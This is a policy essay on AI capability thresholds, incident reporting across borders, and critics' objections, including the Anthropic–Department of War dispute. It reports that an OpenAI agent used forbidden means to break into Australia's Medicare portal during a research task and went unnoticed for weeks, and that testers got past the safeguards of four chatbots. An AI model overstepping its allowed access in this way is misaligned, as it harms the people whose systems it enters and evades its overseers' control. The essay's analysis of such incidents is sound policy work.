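China's binding AI rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments has published the safety framework it promised, and a survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

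Chinese regulators have shown that they can act on a warning, though. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments in early 2026, central authorities restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned firms. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. The regulators acted before a disaster, whereas many of the triggers in Western laws apply only after one. However, restricting the state's own use of a program is much easier than stopping a company from selling one.

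### Emergencies that cross borders

In the Medicare case, an American company's agent broke into an Australian system, and the most demanding reporting deadlines were European. OpenAI then sent its warning to an inbox for the public. Each government needs at least one office that answers at any hour, and every leading developer needs to know how to reach it.

A 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a precedent, requires a country that has an accident to notify other countries it may affect. A similar agreement for AI would probably place the duty on the developer's home government. It would have failed in June because that government did not know about the incident either. Fortune reports that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. An agreement between governments therefore needs either domestic laws that require developers to report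 incidents to their own government, or a duty on developers to warn the affected country directly.

Warning an affected foreign government directly is faster, but a company may not know whom its model has harmed, and it could be reluctant to report the harm to a government that might prosecute it. Going through the company's home government adds a step but brings more help, such as the power to order a shutdown. If an agent is still active, developers should warn both governments at once.

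Wasil and colleagues wanted the United States to prepare for such emergencies through unofficial talks between experts, agreed limits on dangerous uses and a fast way to pass on urgent warnings. Shared definitions would also help. China's guidance has four levels of severity and the scale used by Gomez and colleagues has five, so officials exchanging alerts would first have to work out how the two scales correspond.

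A smaller country also needs some influence over companies based elsewhere. PM&C's review recommends exchanging staff with AI developers and encouraging them to do research, training and safety work in Australia, partly to gain leverage. This could give officials better contacts and earlier news, but it could also make the government slower to punish a company whose investment it wants to keep.

### What exercises have tested

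*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND scenario in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Exercises like this can show whether leaders have realistic options and whether they agree on who may use them.

Simulated council meetings are less likely to find the kind of failure that delayed Australia's response, because the participants already know that there is a crisis. In September, the warning arrived at 2.42 am, and nobody at Services Australia looked at it for about 36 hours. PM&C's review found that Australia had tested its procedures for malicious cyber activity, but those tests had not prepared officials for a company reporting its own agent.

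Governments should therefore also test the path that a warning takes. An AI company could send an unannounced practice report to a public agency on a Friday night, and the lead agency could record when the report reached it. In a second drill, the government could ask a cloud company to identify and suspend a harmless test program, which would show whether the contact works and whether the company accepts the order as lawful. Somani and colleagues also recommend regular exercises for developers, and Zhang and colleagues would base some of them on past incidents and near misses. The Medicare breach would make a good first script if it were changed so that the agent is still inside the network when the email arrives.

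## Objections to using model capability as the trigger

Critics of capability thresholds want governments to look beyond a model's abilities to society's defences, the company behind the model, how much risk the public accepts, or the smaller systems that armies already use. Research on climate agreements also suggests that people may not cooperate to avoid a dangerous threshold when nobody can tell where it is. These objections show that a capability threshold cannot keep a capability from criminals for long and that a model below the threshold may still be unsafe to use, but they do not show that governments should ignore what a model can do.

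### Resilience instead of restrictions

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against restricting models. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and people to stay in control of it. They argue that a model lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. A criminal preparing a phishing attack and a marketing team might both ask for a persuasive email, and the model has no information about the criminal's wider plan, so it must either refuse useful work or help the criminal. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things".

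Some critics of capability triggers argue that the main defences belong at the points an attack has to pass through, such as email filters, browsers, operating systems and checks on orders for biological materials. Restricting models could make matters worse. If developers train models to be useless at finding software flaws, defenders lose the tool while determined attackers train their own. If rules leave only a few suppliers, a weakness in one model exposes every product built on it.

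This objection applies more to restrictions than to testing. Narayanan and Kapoor support early warning systems, incident reports and transparency from developers. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that tests before release could give defenders more time. They consider a measure more drastic, and in need of stronger justification, if it acts on predicted harm instead of demonstrated harm, if it burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and if it bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

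By that standard, a law requiring developers to report test results is fairly mild, while an emergency order to withdraw a model is drastic. Companies have faced drastic measures even without a public threshold. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A threshold in a published law would at least go through the ordinary process that Narayanan and Kapoor want to protect.

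### What the 2026 attacks say about resilience

Much of the 2026 record supports these objections. Good security practice would have stopped most of the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw in the autumn. A threshold for the most advanced models would have done little against attackers using cheap open ones. The US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards on all four chatbots it tested, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that refusals are inherently brittle. They had also warned in May that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

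The record fits less well with their account of how defenders gain the advantage. Their main precedent is earlier software for finding flaws automatically, which has outperformed people for years and which anyone could download. Defenders still benefited from it, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. AI models are also good at finding flaws, but by the end of November, only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had a confirmed fix. Better tools for finding flaws help defenders much less when repairs are the bottleneck. The newest models can also carry out a whole simulated attack, which the older tools could not.

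OpenAI's agents are a harder case for the resilience view. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible that resorts to theft. They expect its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal behaved much like that robot, using forbidden means to pursue an ordinary research task, but OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice.

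The break-in shows that correction can be slow, though it did too little damage to be evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It involved no malicious user and no public release, so a rule about releases would not have prevented it. Better security at the portal might have, as might a capability threshold that required close monitoring of agents inside the company.

The autumn attacks cannot show whether restricting the best models is worthwhile. Attackers mostly reused old methods, as one would expect either if ordinary defences matter most or if limits on access had kept the best hacking models away from most criminals.

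Resilience is least convincing where society can't safely learn from its failures. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that when computer worms first appeared, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Software companies then improved their defences. An engineered pandemic could do enormous damage before anyone could improve the defences against it. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which they recommend, is still a good defence, but where it is missing or incomplete, delaying a dangerous model is more useful in biology than in hacking.

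Their proposal also depends on legislators funding resilience and many agencies working together, which they say the United States does badly. Restricting a company, by contrast, may take only one order from the president. They regard this weakness as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, but it is also a reason to expect the defences to arrive late.

Comparable open models follow within months, so the objection rules out a capability threshold as a lasting barrier, but not as a way to buy time and trigger spending on defences. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports a similar policy even though it rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI. It accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up.

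### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers regardless of which models they are building. Their sample rule applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se" and compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

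Critics' most serious objection to capability triggers is that a company regulated only when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. Such abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. And developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so a rule that applies to each "new model" leads to disputes about what counts as new.

Some dangers come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might look acceptable alone, but they could be dangerous together. Other risks come from the company itself. It might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety check.

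These are good reasons to regulate companies, but spending cannot tell officials when a particular action is due. A developer that spends $5 billion a year does so both before and after its models become able to attack company networks. The two triggers catch different things:

| Situation | Company spending as the trigger | Model capability as the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer avoids testing its models | Covered, so the law can require tests | Missed, unless another rule requires tests |
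| An employee of a large developer steals an algorithm | Covered | Missed |
| A large developer's model becomes able to attack company networks | The company's legal position does not change | Caught, if somebody tests for it |
| A small firm publishes a model with the same ability | Missed | Caught, if somebody tests for it |

Ball and Ramakrishnan still use capability to decide what a company must report once it is covered. Their suggested duties include regular reports on major new capabilities and an extra report on any decision likely to produce a large gain in capability. In a note, they also accept that a rule could apply to any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, though they would write it cautiously while experts disagree about what those abilities are.

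Using both spending and capability as triggers removes most of a company's incentive to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities. If spending brings a company under the law, the company has to test its models, and officials can treat a missing test as a violation. Testers can account for combined models by testing the whole system, including any other models and tools it can use. California and New York also combine two triggers, though theirs are revenue and training compute.

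Companies might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that this would be obvious. A larger problem is that their approach would miss small developers once dangerous capabilities spread to them, and they admit they have no very good answer. Strict rules on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they favour stronger defences for critical infrastructure. Their objection rules out capability as the only trigger for regulation, but a regulated company still needs capability thresholds to know when to act.

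### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to who sets AI thresholds and to what those thresholds leave out. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about one in 10,000, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He also held that engineers in a democracy should only estimate the risk, and that institutions answerable to the public should decide how much of it to accept.

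Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations, citing a supposed arms race with China, have taken over both jobs. They accuse the field of "safety revisionism", by which they mean it borrows the vocabulary of safety engineering but not its standards. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers use it to show that the system meets a target set beforehand. Khlaaf and Myers West say Google DeepMind's framework instead used safety cases to set the target.

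The older standards are more exact. Engineers rate a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, by how often it fails when needed. The first two columns below give the four levels that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce. The third is a calculation of how many consecutive trials must succeed to give 95% confidence that a function meets the level's minimum standard.

| Safety integrity level | Failures when needed | Successful trials needed |
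|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 29,956 |

Chatbot safeguards look very weak by comparison. If the four platforms in the Government Accountability Office's test shared one failure rate against such investigators, that rate would plausibly be between 40% and 100%, well above what even level 1 allows. The comparison is loose because the levels describe how reliably equipment works, while the investigators were trying hard to break the safeguards. But it gives some idea of how far AI developers are from the assurance that other industries expect.

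It is harder to show that AI thresholds in general are laxer, because most state no acceptable level of harm to compare. Criticizing them for this omission is fair, as the low scores from Stelling and colleagues showed. The secret US threshold moves part of the decision from companies to officials but still gives the public no say in how much risk to accept.

The warning about displacement is strongest for military use. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, a US Defense Department task force assessed general-purpose models with broad capability tests instead of established methods for checking a system against its intended use. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. A model could score low on every test of dangerous capabilities and still translate intercepted Arabic badly enough to get civilians killed. Governments should therefore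 never treat a result below a capability threshold as approval to use a model in a weapon or a power plant, and should still apply the existing standards for that use.

However, those standards cannot replace capability thresholds. Engineers need to know what a system is and where it will be used before they can estimate its risk, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, including some its developer never intended. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative, but that view has been hard to defend for hacking since OpenAI's agents broke into real systems in 2026.

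They also acknowledge that a society can take years or decades to agree on acceptable risk. A government facing models that change every few months needs something sooner. It could publish a provisional capability threshold, then revise it to match the level of harm that legislators decide is tolerable. The objection would then change who sets the threshold and how, but the threshold would remain.

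### Smaller systems built for war

Small military models are another blind spot. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that US policy has come to treat the computing power behind a large language model as a measure of how dangerous it is. Armies can get what they need from much smaller systems. Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. They run on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's advanced data-centre chips. Another example is a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

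Such systems matter because they can change the economics of war. If a drone costing thousands of dollars can reliably destroy a vehicle costing millions, the side using the vehicles may not be able to replace its losses. A general-purpose model trained with far more computing power might have no comparable effect.

Gupta and Reddie mainly criticize compute thresholds rather than capability thresholds, calling compute "an unstable substitute for defining and testing weaponization". They want officials to test what a system can do and use the results to set thresholds for chips, data and software. Each test would specify its data, measure of success, operating conditions and hardware. A targeting model, for instance, might have to identify objects from degraded images on a cheap processor. They also want to test what a system can accomplish, not only what it knows, because a model can answer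 questions about chemical weapons without being able to design a workable way to make one.

Their remedy would therefore extend capability testing to more systems, but it would be difficult to apply to all of them. Their definition of a weaponised system includes one that creates "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could cover software for planning supply routes. They exclude some civilian systems, such as a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets. Even so, no testing body could examine every small image-recognition model, and these models are easy to copy.

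A threshold for public release is also the wrong tool when an army builds a system for itself. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Gupta and Reddie think this approach suits AI because it is based on a weapon's effects and intended use. Neither these reviews nor thresholds for commercial models control what a rival army builds. Governments need weapons reviews and military defences as well as thresholds for general-purpose models, since neither set of measures covers the main danger that the other addresses.

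### When nobody knows where the danger line is

The last objection comes from economics and concerns agreements between several parties. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an experimental study, found that fear of a known danger line could make people cooperate. Cooperation collapsed when people were unsure where the line was, but suffered little when they were unsure how bad crossing it would be. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then measured how much uncertainty about the line's location it takes to make cooperation collapse.

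They divided 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. The chips stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Players first announced a nonbinding target for the group and a nonbinding personal pledge, and then chose what to contribute.

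Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range around 150, with every value in it equally likely, and learned the true value after they had contributed.

| Threshold in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

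The sharp change between the second and third rows comes from what a player gains or loses by holding back a single chip. Suppose a group is about to contribute enough to reach the top of its range. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, a gain of €0.95. With a range of 145–155, the missing chip raises the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, an average loss of €1.50, so the player does better to contribute. With a range of 140–160, it raises the chance by only 5 percentage points, an average loss of €0.75, so each player does better to hold back. The incentive switches when the range is about 15.8 chips wide (15 ÷ 0.95).

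Better information can help if it arrives in time and is precise enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. At first, the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $108–132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably, while narrowing it to $84–156 did not help.

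Uncertainty about the threshold looks worse for AI than in any of these games. The highest proposed compute threshold is 100,000 times the lowest, and experts do not agree on how likely the true threshold is to fall at any given point in that range. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players did not know the probabilities of the possible thresholds. Mengesha and colleagues consider the climate findings equally relevant to AI capability thresholds but offer no experiment on AI to support this.

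In the climate game, generous players can make up for a selfish one, but a single AI developer that publishes its model's weights can undo everyone else's restraint, which makes cooperation even harder. The damage from cybercrime, however, grows gradually as models improve, so there may be no single point at which everyone suddenly loses. Exactly where the danger line is then matters less, although the temptation to leave restraint to others remains.

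The most important difference from the experiment is that a government can set its own threshold and enforce it. Scientists may not know which level of hacking ability would cause a disaster, but a law can still require safeguards once a model completes a specified test. Nobody in the experiment could punish players who held back. A fine of just over €0.20 (€0.95 − €0.75) for each missing chip would remove the temptation to do so in the 140–160 game, and a fine of just over €0.80 would remove it in the 100–200 game. Penalties can therefore partly make up for scientific uncertainty.

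Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson for climate policy. When uncertainty is large, they recommend enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Their results are a strong argument against relying on voluntary promises like those made in Seoul, where each company defined its own intolerable risk, but a much weaker one against a legal threshold inside one country. A threshold shared between countries would probably need penalties such as loss of market access. Even an uncertain threshold may be better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people cooperate more when they face one.

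## Objections to giving the state this power

A binding threshold is better than a voluntary promise only if the government enforcing it is competent and reasonably fair. Free-market critics and civil-liberties groups doubt that it would be. Other critics expect governments to act too late to control anything.

### Cost and ignorance

Critics have long objected that officials understand AI less well than developers do, so their rules slow useful work and miss the real dangers. They usually cite California's SB 1047, which would have required safeguards from developers of very large models and from the companies that supply their computing power. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee the models.

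Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53.

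Events soon supported his point about expensive models. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, note that SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost under $6 million. The cost limit would have made the law outdated within months, and legislators would have needed a new bill to change the figure. Earlier drafts had used a definition that was easier to update, and Winter and Bullock think legislators added the cost limit to reassure startups.

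Some free-market writers want governments to enforce existing laws and leave the rest to voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock reject this view but take its best historical argument seriously. Heavy regulation arguably made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. Estimates of the harm a safety rule does can easily leave out such deaths. But nuclear fission also produced weapons, which hardly anyone wants sold freely, so the comparison is persuasive only if AI turns out to be more like a power plant than a bomb.

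The cost objection is much stronger against rules that delay a release than against rules that require reporting. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers report test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock put the burden at about one email every few months from each of roughly five companies. That estimate leaves out the work behind each email, but the companies did not object to the basic idea when the department consulted them. If a company has $50 billion in annual revenue and a new model would raise that by 10%, a 30-day delay would cost it about $410 million, probably many times what it spends on reports.

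Officials' lack of knowledge about AI is a harder problem. Private employers can pay AI experts many times what governments offer, and legislators have a poor record of anticipating technology. In 1992, Congress regulated home audio taping, and the personal computer soon made most of that law obsolete. Such failures are a good reason to avoid detailed rules for models that don't exist yet, but governments should still collect information, because officials who never see test results will stay ignorant. Developers don't know everything about their own systems either. OpenAI, for example, was slow to discover the Medicare breach.

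### Rules that suit the largest companies

Companies that help write a threshold can shape it to hurt their rivals. Some testing and legal costs are the same for large and small companies. If these costs total $10 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.02% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million spends 10%. An established company could sincerely support strict rules and still profit from them.

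A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model or limit it to vetted users would ban downloadable models completely, however much their developers spent on compliance. Companies that sell access to private models would gain because free models compete with theirs. But the rule also has a real safety purpose, since nobody can recall downloaded weights. Officials should therefore apply it only when tests show that a particular model is dangerous.

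The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the "trusted partners" in the June 2026 order could create a tiered system in which some companies get early access to the most capable models. The White House consulted selectively on its framework, which adds to this worry. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing for records that include the names of the participating companies (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Until such details are public, outsiders cannot judge whether large developers influenced the framework to their advantage.

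Companies may also use their influence to weaken the rules for everyone. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they have against current attempts at regulation. California and New York exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties. A government could reduce both kinds of influence by publishing companies' comments on draft thresholds and paying for small developers' tests.

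### Losing ground to China

The risk consultancy RANE warns in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that US limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. OpenAI accepted the June limits on GPT-5.6 but said such a process should not become the long-term default. In *OpenAI limits model release following latest US government intervention*, Whitford (2026) counted the limits as the second such federal intervention in two weeks.

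The threat to development depends on the size of the American lead. The leading downloadable models are mostly Chinese, so their 4–7 month lag in hacking is a rough measure of that lead. Delaying a public release by 30 days would use up between a seventh and a quarter of it. The loss need not grow with each new model, because the developer can train the next one during the delay, but it would grow if lost revenue slowed research. The objection applies most strongly to halts in training, because each day of a halt would shorten the lead by a day.

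Export limits do more immediate harm to sales. A foreign customer who loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one the same day, and the replacement only has to be good enough for the customer's needs. Western companies already find Chinese models useful, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may not want to submit their models to an American intelligence agency, which could push US and non-US markets further apart.

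Some safety rules would protect the American lead. Requiring developers to guard their model weights better, for example, would make the weights harder for rivals to steal. Other rules would slow development, and Barnett accepts that a country adopting them alone risks falling behind. He therefore wants the United States and China to verify each other's restraint, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that today's leaders would agree to this. Until they do, a government has to weigh each delay against how much of its lead it would lose.

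### The state as a customer

Governments want to use dangerous capabilities themselves, for spying and war as well as defence, so they have a motive to punish a developer that refuses to cooperate. The best-documented dispute so far is between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

The following facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the department's terms allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous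 weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department applied the label under two laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions.

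| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | Officials conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models | A heavily restricted model might fail during a military operation |

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply-risk designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The district court found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after it had already taken two of its three measures. Officials also continued contract talks with Anthropic after calling it a threat. At the appeals hearing, the judge who later dissented called the designation "a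 spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The department's best defence is that a military has to know what its software will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which the district court agreed the department could do, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

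The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists employees of OpenAI and Google among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

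The dispute did not involve a capability threshold, so it cannot show how officials would use one. But the NSA, whose director decides which models the June order covers, belongs to the same department. A developer could therefore be in a contract dispute with the department while waiting for its decision on the developer's next model. Courts may not help in time, since the district court took six months to reach its judgment and open models can catch up in four to seven months. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict.

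The administration's June restrictions are more direct evidence about releases. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos ten days after the June order disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress thinks the administration's steps amount to a de facto licensing regime. *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, similarly argues that the order's promise means little if officials can restrict uncleared models after release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the review as voluntary in name but backed by the threat of export controls. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, replied that the aim was only to keep people from getting a "cyber weapon".

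Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, makes the current free-market case in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* He argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that limits on officials are as urgent as rules for developers. This is a strong argument for restricting the power, but it gives little reason to oppose a published threshold, because officials used procurement and export laws to blacklist one company and restrict its model before any capability threshold existed.

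Officials can also interpret old laws very broadly. The Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act for its proposed reporting rule, and Hegseth threatened to use the same act to obtain a model without restrictions. Congress could bar the government from restricting a release on safety grounds unless the model crosses a published threshold or there is a declared emergency. It could also prevent departments that buy AI models from deciding which ones cross the threshold.

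### Free speech

Developers may also challenge release controls in court as censorship. The digital-rights group EFF fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that code is speech. It thinks restrictions on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns. Courts might treat AI models differently from encryption software. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They would still class limits on releasing or accessing a model as a prior restraint, an official block on speech before it happens, which US courts seldom permit.

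*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system because the status of weights is unclear. The US Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, which required censors to decide quickly, get prompt approval from a judge, and prove that the film was not protected. A short delay that only a court could extend would fit these requirements fairly well, but a secret threshold without an appeal would not.

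Even state laws that only require AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Elon Musk's AI company has challenged a California transparency law on these grounds. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes an observer who expects the courts to favour the state. If the company won, governments could lose their mildest tool and have more reason to use harsher ones.

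### Too weak or too late

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, has the opposite concern. He asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to. He thinks they would probably need to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, so a threshold that takes effect only at release would come too late.

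Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, which inspectors have a chance of finding, but the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training creates many copies. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

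| Chance of reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods, including giving finished models more computing power; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can sustain itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across scattered sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
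| Possible | Tampering with chip monitors; company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

He recommends that governments start tracking chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor training and require reports from developers, so that they could later ban training above a compute threshold. He considers the immediate drawbacks relatively small. But he would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, steer those buyers towards cloud companies, and require new chips to verify their location before they work. These measures would give large companies and governments more control over computing, which is what other critics fear. He says little in his paper about how a government might misuse that control.

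His strongest point is that nobody can take back published weights. It is much less certain that a catastrophically dangerous model is close, and he admits that nobody knows which capability would mark the point of no return. He concludes that governments should act early, but a free-market critic would see the same uncertainty as a reason not to regulate against a danger that nobody can measure.

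### Build the means now, restrict later

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course that they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy restrictions for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well later. They would require reports and audits, protect whistleblowers, improve security at AI companies, hire many more experts, and set up a reserve corps of private specialists whom officials could call on in an emergency. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on these preparations, because they consider the cost tiny compared with the possible effects of a technology as important as the Industrial Revolution.

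In a shorter version, Bullock (2026) acknowledges that libertarians may see this as giving the government a tool and hoping it won't invent reasons to use it. He can't promise that officials won't abuse new powers, but he expects companies to benefit if the public suddenly demands regulation, because informed officials could act more precisely. The events of June fit this argument. A poorly informed government still intervened, and its ban on foreign users also hit customers who posed no threat. Better testing might have led to a narrower restriction, though a president who wanted a broad one could still have ignored the testers.

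Winter and Bullock's main safeguard is oversight by elected politicians, which is less useful when the White House is abusing its power. Because of this danger, they leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Such systems might stop some abuses, but they would not have settled the Anthropic dispute, because the department asked for permission for all *lawful* uses. Legislators would have to change the law to prevent surveillance that is legal only because the law is outdated.

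### The facts in dispute

These camps agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Barnett supports reporting, audits and whistleblower protection, as do Winter and Bullock, who also share the free-market worry about premature rules. The camps differ mostly in their answers to four questions.

| Question | Free-market critics | *Radical Optionality* | *The Closing Window* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will officials see the danger in time? | They seldom predict technology well | More likely if they collect information now | Perhaps only after it is too late |
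| Can a government recover from a late start? | Usually, by fixing harms as they appear | Yes, if it has built up the expertise | Often not, once somebody has trained the model |
| What does early action cost? | Lost innovation, and the benefits that go with it | Very little for information, a lot for restrictions | Relatively little for tracking chips |
| Will officials misuse the power? | Yes, and they already have | They might, especially with emergency powers | Hardly discussed |

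Evidence on the first two questions is starting to accumulate. Partial results on UK AISI's simulated network could have given officials two to four months' notice of the first complete attack. The White House took two months to finish a voluntary framework, but the European Commission got its enforcement powers two years after the EU adopted the AI Act. A government that waited for a warning before drafting a binding law would therefore have been too late for this capability.

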